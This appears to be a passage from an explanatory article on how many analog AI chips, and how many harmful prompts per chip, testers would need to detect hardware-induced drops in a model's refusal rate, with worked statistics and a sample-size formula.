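If a model is spread over sixteen chips, as in the cluster that Feng and colleagues used, all sixteen together count as one unit in this calculation. Reprogramming a few chips many times only partly substitutes for testing more of them, because the programming noise would change each time but the stuck devices and manufacturing flaws would not.

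### Why a good average does not clear a single chip

With 41 chips and a standard deviation of 6.7 points, testers would know the average refusal rate for harmful requests to within about 2 points, but individual chips would vary far more. Even if the average exactly matched the original model's rate, about one chip in forty, or 26,000 in a million, would fall at least 13 points below it, assuming a bell curve.

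Testing whether every chip in a sample meets a minimum refusal rate avoids the bell-curve assumption, but it needs larger samples. If 40 chips all pass, a manufacturer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 7% of its chips would fail. Lowering that limit to 1% requires testing 299 chips without a failure.

For a stronger guarantee, the manufacturer would have to test each chip before selling it. The number of prompts this requires depends on how many answers change in either direction. If *q* is the share of prompts on which the chip and the original differ, detecting a net fall of δ takes about

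n = 2.8² · q / δ²

prompts. With answers changing on 20% of prompts, about 160 harmful prompts would be enough to detect a 10-point fall on one chip, but detecting a 3-point fall would take about 1,700. A short test could therefore catch badly affected chips, though not small changes. It would also wrongly flag about 2.5% of sound chips for refusing too little, so flagged chips would need a second test with new prompts.

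A chip can have a normal refusal rate and still answer a few dangerous requests that the model refuses on digital hardware. Testers should therefore also read those replies individually and reject any chip that gives seriously harmful help.
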